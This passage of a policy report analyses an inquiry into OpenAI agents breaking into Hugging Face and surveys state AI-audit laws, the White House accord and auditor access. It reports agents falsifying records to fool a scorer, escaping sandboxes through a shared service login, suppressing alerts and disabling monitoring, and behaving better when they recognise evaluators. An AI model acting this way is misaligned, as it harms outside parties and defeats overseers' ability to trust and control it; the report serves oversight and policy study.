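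There are good replies to the critic. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them data that showed how incomplete its first selection had been. Nothing OpenAI published prevented them from reaching a different view of the agents' motives or from reporting the false entries. Their report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is valuable because readers can't see what was redacted and must rely on someone who did. One of the investigators later called the attack a major warning shot in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so the agreement did not oblige them to play it down.

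On balance, the findings about the agents' behaviour deserve a fair amount of trust. The inquiry reached its conclusions independently, but it was not independent in choosing what to investigate. The limits on its scope did more harm than the redactions, because readers can easily overlook a question the inquiry was not allowed to ask, whereas a redaction is visible in the text.

### The design choices behind the incident

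No single design choice explains the attack. One contributing factor was that OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks. By its figures, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents would have had less reason to look for a way round a task if they could have reported it as impossible and received credit when they were right.

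The scoring made things worse because OpenAI warned the agents of a penalty that its scorer could not apply, and they worked hard to avoid it. Without the warning, the result would probably have been false scores instead of an attack, which would have been less dangerous but would have ruined the measurement. The better design is to actually check the method, on tasks that can be solved.

OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and the longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. Training had also rewarded some of the conduct that followed. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a program without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where OpenAI stored the program, copied it and received a reward. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents tried to probe systems outside the task more often as training went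 on. Cohen and colleagues had warned that agents trained on reward would try to interfere with how they receive it. These agents tried to do so in order to pass one test, and showed no sign of seeking lasting control.

The isolation was weak because every sandbox depended on the same service, Artifactory, and the agents used a shared login for it until early July. OpenAI had not connected the agents to the internet or to each other, so an inspector who checked only their direct permissions would have missed this weakness. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these environments and added separate layers of network control. Staff who receive a severe alarm must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test if it had applied on 27 June.

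*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) quotes researchers who expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The OpenAI agents had already defeated security measures designed by specialists, so developers also need to change what agents try to do.

### From invitation to compulsion

In late July, before its own inquiry began, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. A METR report published in May had already documented 44 cases in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR considers necessary. METR received only part of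 that access for its inquiry at OpenAI.

| What METR asked for | What the inquiry got |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | Slightly over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |
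| A judgment on whether the developer's remedies would work | Outside the agreed scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A narrower one could come first, which would give the public the basic facts sooner.

The critic on LessWrong would go further and legally require companies to submit to an investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. The proposal follows the example of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates air accidents. The NTSB can compel witnesses and documents, and it decides for itself what to ask and publish. The aircraft's manufacturer helps to establish the facts but takes no part in the analysis. The NTSB also doesn't regulate the industry, so it has no earlier decisions of its own to defend.

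An equivalent for AI agents would need a clear trigger, such as an agent entering an outsider's computer systems, and a way to preserve the model as well as the logs. OpenAI's decision to encrypt the main model would be compatible with this if investigators could later run a copy in a secure facility. An inquiry need not be expensive, since three people working for six days with $400,000 worth of computing produced most of what the public knows about these agents' reasoning.

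For now, American authorities are using their existing legal powers. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, telling it to keep everything related to the break-in. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These powers, like the European Commission's formal requests for information, can cover the subjects that OpenAI excluded from the inquiry. But prosecutors are looking for a breach of the law and may have little interest in why a model behaves as it does.

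### California's suit

California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

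An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents stray from their instructions. Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

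Much of California's case on foreseeability comes from OpenAI's own chronology. Staff saw a message board and unauthorised internet access in May, an alarm in June and a full takeover of Artifactory on 5 July, and they restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In its defence, it can say that it fixed the flaw it knew about, that the agents then used a previously unknown one, and that the managers responsible for incidents had not understood what the message board meant. The argument that other laboratories have the same problem is weaker. It may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee.

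Whether OpenAI deceived anyone is a separate question that will depend on what it had promised about its testing. The complaint slightly overstates its case in suggesting that the company learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July started the investigation. But that alarm concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems, and the company needed Hugging Face's help to connect that attack to the break-in at Hugging Face.

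Some of Bonta's evidence comes from material OpenAI chose to publish, including its October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Developers that expect their candid reports to be quoted in a lawsuit have a reason to write fewer of them, unless the law requires them. American aviation law reduces this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of suits for damages, but victims can still prove their case with other evidence.

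## Outside auditors: state laws and the White House accord

The outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack had access to OpenAI because the company invited them. American states have started to regulate what the largest AI developers must publish and who may check it. California began with a disclosure law in 2025, and Illinois added a mandatory yearly audit in July 2026. By December, the White House had persuaded six companies to commit voluntarily to hiring auditors.

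### What California's law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

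The law covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
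|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Yearly review; major changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | By the model's release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
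| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers | Large developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported |

Under SB 53, a company's framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The law does not set the thresholds or require the company to use outside assessors, but it does require the company to follow its framework.

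The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. The state fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could hide an incident without risking a fine under this law.

SB 53 also bans retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A product engineer who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

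### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can examine little of what the law has produced so far. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing anonymised summaries until 1 January 2027. Until then, the public cannot tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

The number may be small because the law defines an incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

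As far as anyone has reported, the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but they did so to fool an automatic scorer during a test of hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the fourth category applied. An agent's entry into another company's servers is not in itself a reportable incident under SB 53, although outsiders would most want to hear about it. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers had limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm and had cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

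*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, which government bodies then check. The report credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois, but recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

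California's SB 53 bans materially false statements and protects whistleblowers, but it gives nobody a new right to inspect a model or a company's records. An earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits, but the final law left them out. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, the audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

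### What Illinois, California and Virginia have enacted

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, published *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Of the three, only Illinois requires any company to have an audit.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), finds that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, and that the audit is its most notable addition. Developers must also report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

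Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

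California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria and procedures by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The first designations could come later, though a news item on the California Senate's website, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, gives January 2028 as the deadline for certifying these organisations. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the other law creates a public register of AI auditors and will bar unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law.

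| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Who audits | A competent firm chosen by the developer, with no financial interest on either side | A registered auditor, which may also have the state's designation |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the framework and transparency rules, and internal controls | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |
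| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The company under audit; a designated organisation's fee cannot depend on the result |
| Who sees the report | The developer in full; the public and state officials with redactions | The company under audit |
| When duties begin | 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028; compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |

Virginia has gone the least far. According to the Transparency Coalition, its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

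The Illinois audit has two gaps. It covers compliance with only one section of the Act, and the duty to report incidents is in another. An auditor could still check how the developer identifies incidents, because the framework must describe this, but is not explicitly required to look for incidents that the developer failed to report. The developer also redacts the report before state officials receive it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act does not explicitly entitle officials to see the full text, so they may be unable to check whether a redaction was justified.

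California's laws give companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This rule is sensible because an audit that guaranteed victory in court would encourage companies to look for the most lenient auditor.

### The White House accord and a Senate bill

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

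By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It will also hire the auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due, so the two may have to start without an agreed measure of success. The list of deadlines doesn't specify what the auditor may see or who will read the report. A company that publicly promised an audit and never had one might face a claim of deceiving consumers, but a company that had a superficial audit would probably be safe.

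Congress could make some voluntary disclosure mandatory. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing a transparency bill that day. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Like the agent bills already described, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with a federal standard instead of the state's, provided the federal standard includes equivalent independent audits.

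### Degrees of access

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets the auditor see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only send questions to an AI system and read its answers will miss much of what matters.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | That a failure can happen, and how often it does in the auditor's own tests | Why it happens, and whether the model behaved well because it recognised the auditor |
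| Internal reasoning and transcripts | What agents did in real use and often what they were trying to do | Motives that a model leaves out of its reasoning, and records that an agent has falsified |
| Model weights | Whether behaviour changes when the auditor alters the model's internal signals or trains it further | How staff use the model and respond to alarms |
| Staff and documents | Whether the company followed its own rules, and what managers knew | Behaviour that nobody at the company has noticed |

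Research at Transluce shows that an auditor can conclude little from good answers alone. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes how the researchers gave leading models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. The average effect was small, but an auditor who writes like an AI researcher may see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

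Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, so an auditor who could read the reasoning could detect the problem. Newer models no longer write this. An auditor with access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can also weaken the internal signals associated with recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards, so a developer can reasonably insist that auditors work on its premises and take no copies.

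Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people. He said an auditor given a million documents can do no more than one given nothing, because the auditor doesn't know which ones matter. An engineer can explain in five minutes which alarm the staff worried about and who decided to ignore it.

The Illinois law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for an audit. It does not expressly mention interviews or permission to run the model, so a developer could refuse both and provide only files. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could still review policies under these limits, but comparing thousands of transcripts would require software and somewhere to store the results. The state could solve much of this by publishing guidance that counts interviews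 and supervised tests as necessary.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. The four companies took part voluntarily and gave METR unusually wide access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they let it use their most capable internal models and shared non-public information, including how they used those models themselves.

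METR organised its findings under the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, and needed different access to assess each. Testing a model can show whether it has the skill to hide a program on a company's servers. METR could also read the model's reasoning, which may suggest a motive. To judge opportunity, METR had to know what permissions the company gives its agents and how it monitors them, which questioning a model cannot reliably reveal.

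METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. This was a judgment about what could happen, not a measured probability. Later events supported it. METR's study period ended on 16 March, and by July OpenAI's agents were working together on the attack on Hugging Face without the company's knowledge, although only to pass a test.

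The assessment did not prevent the attack. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, yet its staff did not stop the test when an alarm went off in June. An outside warning helps only if somebody at the company has to act on it. The Illinois law has a similar weakness, because the auditor must recommend improvements but the developer has no explicit duty to adopt them. Requiring the developer to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing would add little burden.

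METR wrote a private report for each company and also needed the companies' approval to include non-public evidence in the public version, according to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, it removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. SpaceX, which has since signed the White House accord, did not participate. An industry-wide assessment that relies on volunteers will tend to miss the companies with the most to hide, although nothing suggests that this was SpaceX's reason.

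After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked for searches and experiments on training data. These are ways to find out why a model misbehaves, but an auditor doesn't need them to check whether a company kept its promises.

### The comparison with financial auditing

The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the company accounts they approve. The comparison is useful partly because it shows where AI auditing differs from financial auditing.

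Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that existed before the audit began. The Illinois law tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Writing down what good auditors do would not be enough to solve this. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. AI auditors also have no outside institution that can confirm how well aligned a model is, the way a bank can confirm for an accountant how much money a company has.

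Accounting methods transfer better to checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Suppose a framework promises that staff will pause an agent after every severe alarm unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. An auditor draws 60 alarms at random from the log and finds that staff kept the promise every time. If staff had broken it in 5% of cases, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. That is good evidence of discipline, but a single ignored alarm could be the one that matters, as in June at OpenAI, so the auditor should also examine the most serious alarms individually.

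AI auditors also face weaker liability than accountants do. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue the accountants who approved false accounts. The fines in the Illinois law apply only to developers, so a victim of a careless AI audit would have to find a claim under some other law. California can refer auditors who break the rules for enforcement and remove them from its register, which would end their business of auditing compliance with state law. Legislators should be careful about adding unlimited liability, though, because no insurer knows how to price the risk that an approved model will cause a catastrophe, and competent auditors might refuse the work.

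Conflicts of interest arise in both accounting and AI because the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Illinois and California both have rules on auditors' financial interests and forbid fees that depend on the result, although California's fee rule covers only designated organisations. A developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Because there are only a few large AI developers, losing one client would hurt an AI auditor much more than it would hurt a big accounting firm.

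There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit even when the true levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment made several changes together, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a model's alignment. But Illinois could copy the arrangement fairly easily. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect the auditors'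 fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

The prospect of a job with a client can influence an auditor as much as fees can. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, according to the CalMatters page.

Friendship with staff is another source of bias. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive material but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that this would probably lead to "cultural capture", because the evaluators would come to share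 the staff's outlook. However, they would also see daily work instead of what a company prepares for a visit. If enough qualified people were available, replacing the evaluators every few months would keep much of this benefit and give them less time to befriend the staff.

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can properly check the work done in that role. California's lawmakers once thought the industry needed until 2030. Illinois allows until 2028, and the White House dates gave companies four weeks. *Trust but Verify* illustrates how small the pool of auditors is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but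 an auditor who wanted to avoid every such connection would have few people to hire.

AI products also change faster than company accounts. By November 2026, Anthropic had twice replaced the version of Claude Fable that its customers were using in July, so a yearly audit of each model would often describe one no longer in use. The Illinois law partly avoids this problem by having auditors examine procedures, which usually last longer than models. It would help to require a shorter review whenever a developer releases a much more capable model or changes how it monitors its agents.

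### Whether to make audits compulsory

Supporters of compulsory audits can point to the limits of voluntary ones. OpenAI decided which subjects the inquiry into its agents could cover, and a company that disliked METR's assessment could decline the next one. A legal duty also protects companies that want to allow inspection from competitors that save time and money by refusing it. Developers can hardly claim that outside access is impossible, since four of the largest have already granted it.

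Opponents of compulsory audits object that standards are lacking, and the objection is serious. If nobody can yet measure whether an agent is aligned, an audit may produce a certificate that means little but reassures customers and judges. Auditors in short supply could charge high prices for a quick check of documents. The Illinois law encourages such weak audits to some extent, because auditors check whether a developer has kept to a framework that the developer wrote. A company can pass easily by making vague promises, and it risks a fine if it sets strict limits and misses them. Publishing the frameworks reduces the temptation to be vague, since outsiders can compare them and a company must justify any major change within 30 days. But a company writing its first framework can set weak limits from the start without having to justify a change.

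A full yearly audit would cost more than the short inquiry at OpenAI, but the law applies only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Cost is a much weaker objection to auditing companies of that size than it would be to auditing every small firm that sells an agent.

The objection about standards is a stronger reason to limit what auditors certify than to keep them out. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it described, whether staff acted on alarms, and whether published summaries match the full results. At present the public has to take the company's word on these matters of fact. The auditor should state plainly in its report that it is not certifying the model as safe. Standards are also more likely to develop if auditors have real cases to work on, as long as they can publish enough for others to criticise their methods.

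### Agents that other firms build

Most companies that sell agents have never trained a frontier model, so the Illinois audit does not apply to them. It can cover their agents only through the model's developer. Under the Act, deploying a model includes making it available to others for "combination with other software", which describes building an agent on it. The developer's framework and risk assessments should therefore cover what other firms' agents might do, and an auditor can check for this.

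That check would not cover the finished agent. When HubSpot's customers build agents on OpenAI's models, for example, an auditor at OpenAI could examine how the company tests a model's use of tools and what it tells HubSpot about the risks. The auditor would not see which actions a customer allows without approval, and OpenAI may not know either. An auditor at the developer also cannot confirm that an agent still uses the model version that the developer tested.

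The kinds of harm the law covers limit it even more. An agent that rejected qualified women or emptied a small firm's bank account would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. The Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, as might happen when a badly designed scaffold deletes a customer's files. The audit would therefore not cover most of the failures that users of agents are likely to encounter, even if the developer had also built the agent.

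California's two laws could reach further because they cover AI systems as well as models. A firm that sells a hiring agent could ask a designated organisation to examine the whole product, including its tools, permissions and approval steps. SB 813 doesn't require this, but an employer could require such an audit before buying the agent, and the firm might want the evidence in case an applicant sued. For agents that make important decisions about people or move large sums, a state could require a product audit as well as an audit of the underlying model. The agent's auditor could then rely on the model audit for questions about training and concentrate on what the firm had added.

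The agent's auditor would need the unredacted findings about the model to do this, but the Illinois law does not require the developer to share them with anyone who builds on the model. States could require developers to give the findings in confidence to registered auditors of agents built on their models.
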